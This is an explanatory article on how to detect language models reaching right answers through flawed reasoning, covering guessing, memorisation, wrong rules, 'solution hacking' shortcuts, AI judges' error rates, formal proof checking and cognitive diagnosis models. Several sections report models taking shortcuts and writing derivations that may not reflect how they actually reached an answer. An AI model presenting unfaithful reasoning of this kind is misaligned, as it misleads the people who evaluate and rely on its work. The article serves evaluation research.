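# Detecting right answers reached by flawed reasoning in language models

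## How a wrong method can give a right answer

A language model can answer a question correctly by a method that would fail on a similar question, and so can a person. Asked to simplify the fraction 16/64, a pupil may cross out the two sixes and write 1/4, which is correct. But crossing out digits is not valid arithmetic. On 16/65 the same method gives 1/5, or 0.2, when the true value is about 0.246. A test that marks only final answers gives the pupil full credit for 16/64, and most widely used tests of language models are marked this way.

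The crossing-out rule rarely works. If the numerator has the digits a and b, and the denominator has the digits b and c, the fraction is (10a + b)/(10b + c), and crossing out b leaves a/c. The two are equal only when c(9a + b) = 10ab. Both sides equal 60 for 16/64, but someone can cross out the sixes without checking this. Of the 360 proper fractions of this form without zeros, the rule gives the right value for four: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the same four as the only such two-digit cases. The mistake is also easy to miss. Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017) retells a story in which the author Haim Shapira cancelled the sixes in 64/16 in front of his students, and nobody objected for a whole minute.

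Here, a procedure is sound if it would give correct answers across the kind of problem asked, for reasons that justify them. A flawed success is a correct final answer that came from an unsound procedure. The reasons matter because a pupil who learned to cross out digits in only those four fractions would always be right on them, but would have no reason for the step. The kind of problem must also be specified before anyone can judge whether a procedure is sound. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so success there would not predict success with larger numbers.

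An unusual method can be sound. Halving the top and bottom of 16/64 four times takes longer than dividing both by 16, but is just as valid. A marker who flags every departure from the textbook will therefore flag some sound solutions. Sound methods also sometimes produce wrong answers because the solver makes a slip.

### Five routes to a flawed success

A solver can answer a test question correctly without a sound procedure by guessing, making errors that cancel, following a wrong rule that happens to work, picking up on a cue to the answer, or remembering it. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists memorisation, spurious correlation and cancelling errors, and concludes that final-answer accuracy cannot distinguish these from sound reasoning.

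How often a guess is right depends mostly on the question's format. On a multiple-choice question with one right option and three wrong ones (distractors), a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. A solver who can rule out two distractors and guesses between the other two options is right half the time.

Errors cancel when a later mistake undoes an earlier one. Suppose three books cost $12 each and the shop takes $5 off the total. A solver who multiplies 3 by 12 and gets 35, then subtracts 4 instead of 5, still gets the correct $31. The solver was lucky but, unlike someone guessing, did real work, and most of it may have been correct.

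A wrong rule is more troublesome because it is consistent. Some children always subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives the right answer to 58 − 23 and the wrong one to 52 − 28. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a similar case from experiments by Strachan and colleagues, who gave several language models tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. LLaMA2-70B, a model from Meta, did poorly on most of the tests but beat humans and GPT-4 on the hard one, which asks about a faux pas, where a character says something hurtful or awkward without knowing a relevant fact. The model had a fixed tendency to answer that characters did not know things, which was correct for the original stories. When the researchers added stories implying that the character did know, the model failed to adjust.

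A solver that relies on a cue responds to a feature of the item that goes along with the right answer but does not justify it. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its handler's involuntary movements. For a language model, the cue might be the position of an option or a turn of phrase. Lin cites an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' choices. This shows that irrelevant features can change a model's answer, though it is not an example of a right answer reached by flawed reasoning, because the dilemmas have no answer key.

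Language models can sometimes recall answers because developers train them on enormous amounts of text, which may include the test. Researchers call this contamination. Bean and colleagues warn that remembering part of an answer, or closely related material, can also undermine a result. Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. A recalled answer is a flawed success only when the item was supposed to make the solver work something out. A test of multiplication tables, for example, is meant to check whether pupils remember that 7 × 8 = 56.

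### Written steps and internal computation

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) defines language models as systems optimised to predict the next word in a sequence. Large models contain billions of parameters, which are numbers set during training. To produce each word, the model uses these parameters in a long series of calculations on the text so far. The intermediate results are numbers called activations. A researcher with access to the model can record all of them, but they are not labelled with the method the model is using.

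A model's "reasoning" can mean two things. One is the written reasoning, also called chain of thought, which consists of the steps the model writes before or alongside its answer. The other is the internal computation that produced the answer. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects that computation. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) points out that it may not be faithful, and argues that benchmarks measure what models produce and not how they produce it.

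*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the answer and the reasoning separately, each as correct or incorrect, which gives four possible outcomes. The reasoning score is an expert's view of whether the written chain is a valid derivation, so it may not reflect how the model reached the answer. A model could recall an answer and then write a flawless derivation of it, which would be classed as full success. In principle, a model could also compute an answer soundly but write up the steps carelessly, which could be classed as flawed success, meaning a correct answer with incorrect reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of the correct answers of three small models, and this figure also describes the written steps.

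### What a score presupposes

Educational testers have worried about this for decades. They use the term construct validity for how well the evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of what it is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. One kind of evidence concerns response processes, or whether test takers do the thinking that the score presupposes. According to *Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014), the American testing profession's *Standards* first listed this explicitly as a source of validity evidence in 1999. That edition warned about items that "can be solved in ways that were not intended".

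To gather such evidence, testers ask people to think aloud or to explain their answers afterwards, and they record eye movements and response times. The developers of a Massachusetts test for adult learners, for instance, examined response times and rejected the possibility that examinees were guessing without reading the items. Slides from the National Assessment Governing Board's *Evidence based on Response Processes* apply the idea to tests of higher-order thinking, where the tester has to show that people are not just recalling something. Few testers collect this evidence. Padilla and Benítez cite a review in which only 1.8% of validity papers looked at response processes.

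Testers also examine the response pattern, which is a test taker's whole set of answers, including which distractors they chose. This pattern may reveal a wrong rule that testers couldn't detect from a single right answer.

Neither habit has carried over well to language models. Researchers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with an answer key. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks. About 81% used exact matching against the key for at least part of the scoring, and 41% used nothing else. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to researchers going straight from a vague concept like "reasoning" to a test, without first settling what would count as an instance of it.

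Desai (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested benchmarks' labels against data from 56 benchmarks and 53 models. If "reasoning" benchmarks measure reasoning, they should rank models more similarly to one another than to other kinds of benchmarks, but often they did not. Rankings on the accuracy part of the social bias benchmark BBQ matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks better than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Model size weakens this evidence against the reasoning benchmarks, because bigger models tend to do better at almost everything, and Kearns found that size can obscure the differences between abilities in this kind of analysis. Still, a high score on a benchmark labeled "reasoning" does not establish that a model reasoned.

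Lin adds that a test validated on people rests on assumptions about how people answer, and a model may produce the same answers by an entirely different process, which Lin calls mechanistic substitution. Thinking aloud is also a weaker check on a model than on a person, because the model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### How much a right answer shows

Some arithmetic makes the problem more precise. Let p be the share of solvers who use a sound procedure on a certain kind of item, c the rate at which those solvers get it right, and g the rate at which everyone else gets it right. Then the probability that a solver used a sound procedure, given a correct answer, is

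P(sound given correct) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)g)

Out of 1,000 solvers with p = 0.6, 600 use a sound procedure, and with c = 0.95, 570 of them answer correctly. If the other 400 guess blindly among four options, g = 0.25 and 100 of them answer correctly. Sound procedures therefore produce 570 of the 670 right answers, or about 85%. For a single model, p can be read as the share of such items on which it uses a sound procedure.

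A tester sees only that 67% of solvers got the item right, and very different values of p and g give that same score. If the unsound solvers could rule out two distractors, g would be 0.5 and the same score would imply a p of about 0.38. The chance that a given right answer came from sound reasoning would then be 0.54 instead of 0.85.

Flawed reasoning is less likely to give a right answer when questions are open-ended, at least if the model is guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared the correctness of written solutions and answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that the two very rarely differed. Its explanation is that invalid reasoning is unlikely to reach the right answer when so many answers are possible. When models instead had to pick the better of two responses, they often picked correctly but gave a flawed critique. Open-ended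 questions should therefore reduce right answers from guesses and stray errors. They do less to prevent right answers from recall, which works however many answers are possible, or from wrong rules, such as a faulty rule for subtraction, which can give right answers without any options to choose from.

Asking more questions can make it easier to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Suppose each solver keeps to one procedure and answers two items correctly. If the two results are independent for solvers of each kind, c and g are both squared, and the probability of soundness rises to 0.5415/0.5665, or 0.96.

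But that independence fails if the unsound solvers share a wrong rule that fits both items. Say a quarter of them follow such a rule and the rest get both items wrong. Then g is still 0.25 for each item, but the chance of an unsound solver getting both right is also 0.25, not 0.0625. The probability of soundness is now 0.5415/0.6415, or 0.84. The second right answer has slightly lowered the figure, because sound solvers sometimes slip, while this wrong rule always gives the right answer on these items. A test made of the four lucky fractions would be worse still. If results were independent, four right answers would put the probability of soundness above 0.99, but a pupil who crosses out digits gets all four right.

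Language models are especially prone to repeating the same error. Lin notes that a model's answers all come from the same parameters and training, so a thousand answers from one model are not like answers from a thousand people. Repeating a question can help expose a lucky guess, but a wrong rule tends to produce the same answer each time. A second question helps if an unsound solver who got the first one right is less likely to get it right than a sound solver, whose chance is c. The lower the unsound solver's chance, the more strongly a right answer suggests sound reasoning. For example, crossing out the shared digit gives the right answer for both 16/64 and 19/95, so a tester who has already asked about 16/64 learns little about whether the model uses this method by asking about 19/95. The tester learns much more from 16/65, where crossing out the 6s gives 1/5, which is wrong.

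## Checking written solutions by experts and by AI judges

A tester who can see a pupil's working may not need a second question to spot flawed reasoning. If the pupil has crossed out the sixes in 16/64, the tester can see that the 1/4 came from an invalid cancellation. Language models usually write out their steps too, so researchers can mark the steps as well as the answer. Subject experts are slow and expensive, so most large counts of flawed solutions come from AI judges, which are language models asked to decide whether a solution is sound. Experts and AI judges both see only the written reasoning, which may not match the computation that produced the answer.

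Published estimates of the share of correct answers with flawed working range from 8% to 69%. A close expert reading of physics solutions found that the argument for the answer failed in only about 1% of those with correct answers. The studies used different models and questions, but much of the gap comes from differences in what they count as a flaw and from judges' mistakes.

### Shortcuts in place of a derivation

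Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the correct answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut instead of the reasoning that the problem targets. A solution must meet three criteria to count as a hack. The shortcut must replace a targeted step, so guessing an incidental value does not count. It must bypass the targeted skill, so unusual but legitimate methods do not count either. Finally, the reasoning must fail to establish the answer, for example by showing only that one candidate fits some of the conditions.

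The same technique can therefore be a hack in one solution and fine in another. One model was asked to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and checked that it fits, but never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so the solution didn't rule them out. In a clean solution to a similar problem, the model first derived an equation linking the two unknown masses, then tried iron, checked every condition and ruled out the alternatives. A physics problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope gave a clearer example of a hack. The model got stuck on the forces, wrote "let's recall known fact", and gave the shape it remembered with a two-line justification.

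The paper's main mathematical example is less convincing, because the model's method was sound. The task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack on all three tests, partly because the search "verifies only that the discovered candidate matches the given product". But a matching product proves that the answer is correct. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, so no other six primes can multiply to the given number. A thorough search also cannot miss the right six, because the sixth root must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. The method would therefore work on every problem of this kind. At most, the model avoided the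 number theory that the problem's author hoped to see.

The quadratic equation in the paper's opening example has the same weakness. A solver who tries numbers until two of them satisfy the equation exactly has found all its roots, since a quadratic has at most two.

So the definition, as applied, picks out solutions that skip the intended skill, and some of these, though probably a minority, are sound. The AI judges classified about 16% of the flagged mathematics solutions as numerical search or enumeration, and under 6% in each of physics and chemistry. In most of the rest, the model had guessed or recalled a formula or answer. These labels are rough, though. An earlier version of the judge agreed with experts on the type of shortcut less than half the time.

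### How many solutions the judges flagged

The main collection has 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The problems come from science and mathematics competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Three models judged the solutions by majority vote. Their input included the problem and the solution but not the reference answer.

The judges flagged 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, 37.4% of solutions to HLE questions, and 2.2% of a separate set of 603 solutions to easy textbook problems. The paper defines a hack as having a correct answer, but all three figures include solutions with wrong answers, so they don't measure how often models reach right answers by flawed reasoning. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of difficulty, because only strong models answered the textbook problems. When Ren and colleagues kept only the strongest model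 of each family, the figures were 2.2% for textbook problems, 16.1% for competition problems and 26.3% for HLE questions.

Among correct answers, the judges flagged the smallest share for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (8.2%) and the largest for GPT-4.1 (44.1%), an older model that the researchers included as a weak reference point. The share was about 21% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The voting rule may have helped Gemini, which was one of the three judges. No model judged its own work, and a judge's solution counted as a hack only if both other judges agreed. Solutions from models outside the panel counted as hacks with two votes out of three.

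Ren and colleagues then told three of the models not to take shortcuts and let them say when they could not solve a problem rigorously. The strictest of four wordings required the model to name its method before starting and mark each key step as derived or guessed. On hard problems, flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of solutions that were both correct and unflagged fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The researchers infer that most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

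The figures only partly support that. Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, 4.8 came from solutions the judges would have flagged and 3.4 from solutions they would have accepted. In physics, accepted solutions made up 5.8 of the 6.9 points lost. A strict instruction evidently stops models from giving some answers they can derive. A milder instruction, which allowed search where it was the proper method, cut accuracy only to 39.8% and left the share of solutions that were both correct and unflagged at 35.1%. Any such instruction might also change how a model writes up its solution without changing how it finds the answer.

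### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

To check the judges, Ren and colleagues had PhD-level experts label 300 solutions, with one expert per solution. In the published counts, the panel of judges caught 63 of the 103 hacks that the experts confirmed (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%). In one miss that shows why the work is hard, an early version of the judge accepted a model's claim to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

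The paper treats all its rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false flags in the labelled set, where 35% of solutions were hacks. Where hacks are rarer, there are fewer to miss and more clean solutions to flag by mistake, so the rates may not be lower bounds there.

Let t be the true share of hacks, s the share of hacks that the judge catches, and f the share of clean solutions that it flags. The total share flagged, r, is

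r = st + f(1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (r − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it as the way to report their results. For the panel, s is 0.612 and f is 0.168, so a flagged share of 21% corresponds to a true share of about 9.4%. The flagged and true shares are equal at about 30%, and the panel overstates lower shares and understates higher ones. Ten of the eleven models had flagged shares under 30% among their correct answers.

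*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction becomes unstable for weak judges, because s − f is then small and dividing by it magnifies every error. Here s − f is 0.44. With only 190 clean solutions to measure it on, the false-flag rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 23%. If it is 12% and the judge flags 21% of solutions, the corrected hack rate is about 18%. If it is 21% or more, the same flagged share gives a corrected rate of zero.

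The correction also assumes that s and f stay the same from one set of solutions to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 comparisons between peer reviews, and calls this assumption plausible but untested for pairs of human reviews. The assumption is false for the shortcut judges. The panel flagged 17% of clean solutions but only 2.2% of the textbook solutions, so it must wrongly flag a far smaller share of solutions to easy problems.

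The researchers chose the 300 solutions using an earlier AI judge, sampling 107 that it had flagged and 193 that it had passed, so that the experts would see enough hacks. A sample like this contains too many solutions that look suspicious to an AI judge, including sound ones, which raises both the catch rate and the false-flag rate.

The earlier judge's results show how large this effect can be. Experts confirmed 67 of its 107 flags and found 40 more hacks among the 193 solutions it had passed. Within the sample, it caught 63% of hacks and wrongly flagged 21% of clean solutions. If it flagged 200 of 1,000 solutions in the full collection, and experts found hacks in the same proportions of flagged and passed solutions as before, about 125 of the flagged solutions would be hacks, and so would about 166 of the 800 it passed. It would then have caught only 43% of hacks and wrongly flagged 11%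 of clean solutions. The true rate of hacks would be 29%, compared with the 20% flagged.

An appendix to the paper uses this second method, which raises the estimates for the three strongest models from about 31% to 37% in mathematics, 13% to 22% in physics and 21% to 38% in chemistry. The method suits the way the researchers drew the sample better than the first one does. For those three models on hard problems, the true rate of hacks (on the paper's broad definition) is probably higher than the flagged rate. But this method does not work everywhere either. On the textbook problems, it would imply that over a fifth of solutions were hacks, which is hard to believe. The published error rates also mix solutions with right and wrong answers, so they cannot be used to tell whether the 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers flagged is too low or too high. Experts would need to label a random sample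 of each model's correct answers to find out.

### Judges against human markers in competition mathematics

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people mark 859 competition mathematics solutions with correct final answers, and then had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the same solutions as an AI judge. The solutions came from two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The people found flawed reasoning in 304 of them, or 35%. Gemini flagged 295 of those 304, but also 93 of the 555 that the people had accepted. The paper reports a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 83.2%, and says that the judge makes very few spurious accusations. But those figures measure how well it recognises sound solutions, and about a quarter of the solutions it flagged were sound by the human marking.

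| Source of the questions | Correct solutions | Flawed, according to people | Flawed, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 44 (14%) | 94 (30%) |
| AIME | 71 | 29 (41%) | 36 (51%) |
| AMC | 236 | 107 (45%) | 122 (52%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) | 136 (58%) |

Gemini judged twice as many solutions flawed as the human experts did on MATH, the set with the fewest flawed solutions, and came within five percentage points of their rate on OlympiadBench, which had the most. It wrongly flagged a similar share of sound solutions on both sets (18% and 16%), but MATH had far more sound solutions to flag. Even the human rate of 14% on MATH is higher than expected, given the earlier finding that right answers rarely come with wrong solutions on these problems, though the model here was small and the markers were strict.

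Mang and colleagues judged solutions strictly, as their six types of flaw show. One type is numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64. Another is the miracle step, where the working is confused or wrong and the correct expression suddenly appears. But the most common type was skipping a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero, which a pupil could often repair in one line. Another type covers errors that don't affect the answer. One solution in the paper's appendix derives the answer correctly, makes a slip in an unnecessary check at the end, and still counts as flawed. Under the definition used here, that solution is sound, so the 35% is probably too high as a rate of flawed success for these two models.

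The same appendix has a better example of luck. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model treated each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the correct answer, (−7, −1), because every two rounds return a point to where it was. The mistake gives the right answer whenever the number of rounds is a multiple of three. If the point had reached (−7, −1) after four rounds, the same mistake would give (−7, 3) instead of the correct (−7, −1).

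To see where miracle steps come from, the researchers had the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. The researchers suspect the model memorized some answers from its training data. They also say that the link is only a correlation and that other causes, such as easier problems, may contribute.

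The researchers then tested four larger models on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with flawed reasoning. People found flaws in 4 of 29 correct solutions by GPT-5, 8 of 27 by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 by Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini. The results show that much stronger models sometimes use flawed reasoning on the same questions. Because of how the questions were chosen, the fractions do not show how common it is overall for models to reach right answers through flawed reasoning. The o4-mini figure is doubtful even as evidence that the model's reasoning was sometimes flawed, because it left out so many steps that the markers had trouble checking its work.

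### An average score that hides which step failed

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* reports the highest rate of flawed reasoning, 50–69% of correct answers by three small models, but the rate depends heavily on how solutions were scored. Three AI judges from 2024 gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. A solution counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

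An average gives every step the same weight, regardless of how much it matters. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75 and fails, even if nothing else in the solution depends on that step. A two-step solution also fails if the judges find one step slightly incomplete. But a ten-step solution scores 0.9 and passes when a single wrong step invalidates its argument. The rate therefore depends on how a model divides its work into steps as well as on how well it reasons.

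The paper reports substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only among the AI judges. It doesn't compare them with human markers, so there are no error rates from which to correct the 50–69%. The paper's analysis of its opening example is also incomplete. Asked for 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The paper points out that 0.2 should be 0.15, but there is a second error, since 80 × 0.2 is 16. Either the two errors cancelled by luck or the model already had the 12 from somewhere else.

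### When the error does not matter

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, set a clearer standard by looking for the first false step. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from HLE in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. A step counted as an error if it made a false claim, even one the model later corrected, but not if it only left out a derivation. This standard is almost the reverse of looking for shortcuts, because a solution that recalled the shape of the elastic rope without deriving it could pass, while a full derivation with a harmless slip would fail. An ordinary step checker that Ren and colleagues tried on their own solutions flagged 53% of the ones without shortcuts.

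Of the 237 physics solutions, 154 had correct answers, and 24 of those (16%) contained an error. In eight of the 24, the error was in a side exploration or the model had repaired it. In seven, it was in an extra claim that the answer didn't need. In another seven, it was a slip in numbers or algebra that left the result unchanged. The argument for the answer failed in only two, about 1% of the solutions with correct answers.

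One of those two questions asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes the instrument, including whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model argued that an amplitude goes down and answered "down". The frequency does go down, but that is because the mute adds mass. In the other question, the model had to count the values of a certain kind below 14. It wrongly concluded that the values come in identical pairs. The two values it treated as identical are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

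The count of two flawed successes may be too low. In one of the seven solutions with harmless slips, the model put the same wrong factor into both halves of a calculation, where it squared to one and disappeared. Errors that cancel count as flawed success here. If all seven solutions counted, the total would be nine out of 154, or about 6%.

The labels are also uncertain. Physicists read 174 of the solutions, and two AI models debated all 237 separately. On the solutions both covered, the physicists and the AI models agreed 96% of the time about whether the answer was correct and 79% of the time about whether the reasoning contained an error. When both named a faulty step, they named the same one only 51% of the time. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs agreed on the exact step in 43% of cases. The lead author settled the disputes without seeing which side had proposed which label,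 and those rulings decided 16 of the 24 crucial cases.

It can be unclear whether an answer is even correct. The researchers closely examined 99 HLE questions and judged the reference answer wrong or physically defective in 16. A model that reproduces a wrong reference answer gets credit whatever its reasoning. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists therefore checked the question and its reference answer before deciding whether the model or the automatic grader had made the mistake.

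### Giving the judge the correct answer

Yeadon and colleagues found that giving eight AI judges the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions that a judge flags and the share of clean ones that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

Nearly all of the gain in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a hidden error, the share flagged fell by 8 points, though with so few cases the true change could be anything from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise. The judges had been told in their prompt that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. Comparing only the final answers with the reference would have scored 0.888 on these solutions while missing every error in those with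 correct answers.

These two groups of solutions might differ in other ways, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they changed only the answer they gave the judge. They told seven judges that the wrong answers in 82 solutions were correct. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a judge with no answer had found the exact step where the solution first went wrong. The judges passed 55% of those cases when told the wrong answer was correct, compared with 1% when given the true answer.

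The reverse also happened when the researchers gave the judges 50 clean solutions and told them that a different, wrong answer was correct. Flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the judge blamed a step in the middle of the solution, where the researchers' labels showed no error. Stronger judges were no less easily misled. Claude Fable 5 was the best of the eight judges when given no answer, but its flagging rate on the wrong solutions fell from 83% to 19% when it was given the false answer.

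A judge can reasonably use a trusted answer as evidence, since solutions with correct answers are more often sound. But that evidence is misleading when a solution reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning, which is a problem for a tester interested in those solutions. Hiding the answer from the judge, as Ren and colleagues did, avoids this problem. A judge that has the answer can still do well if the flaws are obvious enough. Gemini had the answer when it caught 97% of the flawed solutions by the 4-billion-parameter model, and its prompt described six types of flaw to look for.

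### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a computer can check an argument without relying on anyone's judgement. The solver writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that it follows from the axioms and definitions. If the kernel accepts the proof, the argument is valid. It would reject a miracle step, which jumps to the right answer without justification, or a general pattern inferred from only three cases.

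The kernel checks the proof of a formal statement, but someone has to translate the original question into that statement, and the translation can be wrong. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, including 398 for defects that the computer could confirm, such as statements with a counterexample. Some problems appear in several versions, so these counts can include the same fault more than once.

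Many mistakes in translating problems into Lean come from Lean's conventions. For natural numbers, Lean sets 2 − 3 equal to 0, so a − b + b is not always a. A translator who forgets this can make a true statement false or otherwise change the problem. In one problem, the translated conditions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a short proof with no relevant mathematics would pass. Other translations leave out part of the task. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) notes that a model gets full credit for proving an oversimplified version of a problem.

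The software around the kernel can also fail. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success when the kernel had not checked the proof in the ordinary way. At least three proofs attributed to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

One protection is to agree on the formal statement before anyone tries to prove it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 statements led by Google DeepMind, works this way. Experts review each statement, and AI systems regularly try to prove or disprove the statements, because a surprisingly easy proof is often a sign of a bad translation. Contributors have fixed 291 bad translations so far. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, the collection already held both statements, and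 formal proofs of those statements confirmed the results.

Checking a proof also doesn't reveal how the solver found it. Lean will confirm that 16/64 = 1/4 even for a pupil who got the answer by crossing out the sixes, because Lean does the arithmetic itself. For questions that ask for a value, *Formal Conjectures* requires the solver to supply the value and then prove that it is right. The value can be a lucky guess, because the proof still justifies it. But a model may have recalled the whole proof or tried thousands of candidates until one passed, so a valid proof of one result is weak evidence about how the model will handle the next problem.

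## Cognitive diagnosis: inferring skills from patterns of answers

An expert marker or a proof checker examines one solution at a time, while educational testers often ignore the working and look at which of many related questions a pupil got right. If a pupil fails a simple subtraction question that needs borrowing but correctly answers a harder one that also needs it, the tester has reason to doubt the right answer. A cognitive diagnosis model quantifies that doubt. Researchers have fitted cognitive diagnosis models to the benchmark answers of thousands of language models, mostly to find out what each language model is good at.

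### From a table of skills to a probability

Every cognitive diagnosis model needs a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the item requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces the idea to work by Tatsuoka in 1983 and argues that building the table by hand is the main obstacle to using these models at scale.

Take three multiple-choice questions about fractions, each with five options:

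- Write 9/12 in lowest terms. This requires reducing (skill A).
- 3 1/5 is the same as 2 and how many fifths? This requires borrowing (skill B).
- Work out 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 in lowest terms. The usual method is to borrow, which gives 3 16/12 − 2 7/12 = 1 9/12, and then reduce to 1 3/4. The row for this combined question therefore has a 1 under both skills.

The best-known diagnosis model is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It gives each solver a skill profile, a list with a 1 for each skill the solver has and a 0 for each one missing. Two skills allow four profiles: neither, A only, B only and both. From the profile and the item's row in the Q-matrix, DINA works out an ideal response η, which is 1 if the solver has every required skill and 0 otherwise. If α is the solver's entry for a skill and q is the item's entry, then

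η = product of α^q over all skills

A skill the item doesn't need has q = 0, so it contributes a factor of 1 and doesn't change the product. Missing even one skill the item needs makes the product 0.

Solvers don't always give the ideal response, so DINA sets the probability of a right answer to c when η = 1 and to g when η = 0. The slip rate, 1 − c, is the probability that a solver who has the required skills still gets the item wrong. For a physics test, *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) defines the guessing parameter g as the probability that students who lack some of the required skills answer correctly.

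Two variants change the rule for combining skills. DINO replaces "and" with "or", so any one of the listed skills is enough. G-DINA gives each combination of the required skills its own success rate. The combined fraction question would then have four rates instead of two, and a pupil who can reduce but not borrow might answer it correctly half the time.

### One pattern of answers, worked through

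Suppose c = 0.9 and g = 0.2 for all three questions, and the four profiles are equally likely before the test. A pupil gets the reducing question right, the borrowing question wrong and the combined question right. For each profile, DINA multiplies the probabilities of the three results, then divides the product by the sum of all four products.

| Profile | Probability of right, wrong, right | Probability of the profile, given these answers |
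|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 | 0.12 |
| Reducing only | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144 | 0.55 |
| Borrowing only | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Both skills | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.31 |

The pupil has both skills with probability 0.31, so there is a 69% chance that the pupil answered the combined question correctly while lacking at least one of the skills it is said to require. That chance would have been 40% if the tester had seen only that answer, and 10% if the pupil had also got the borrowing question right.

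Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, explain the approach with a more extreme case. A medical student fails a question on reading heart traces and another on drug treatment, but correctly answers a question that needs both skills. They conclude that the student has mastered neither skill. Under DINA, with the numbers used here, the chance that the student answered correctly without having both skills would be 95%.

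These figures depend on g. If the questions were open-ended and g were 0.05, the 69% would fall to 36%, because a right answer without the skills would be so rare that a slip on the borrowing question would be the more likely explanation.

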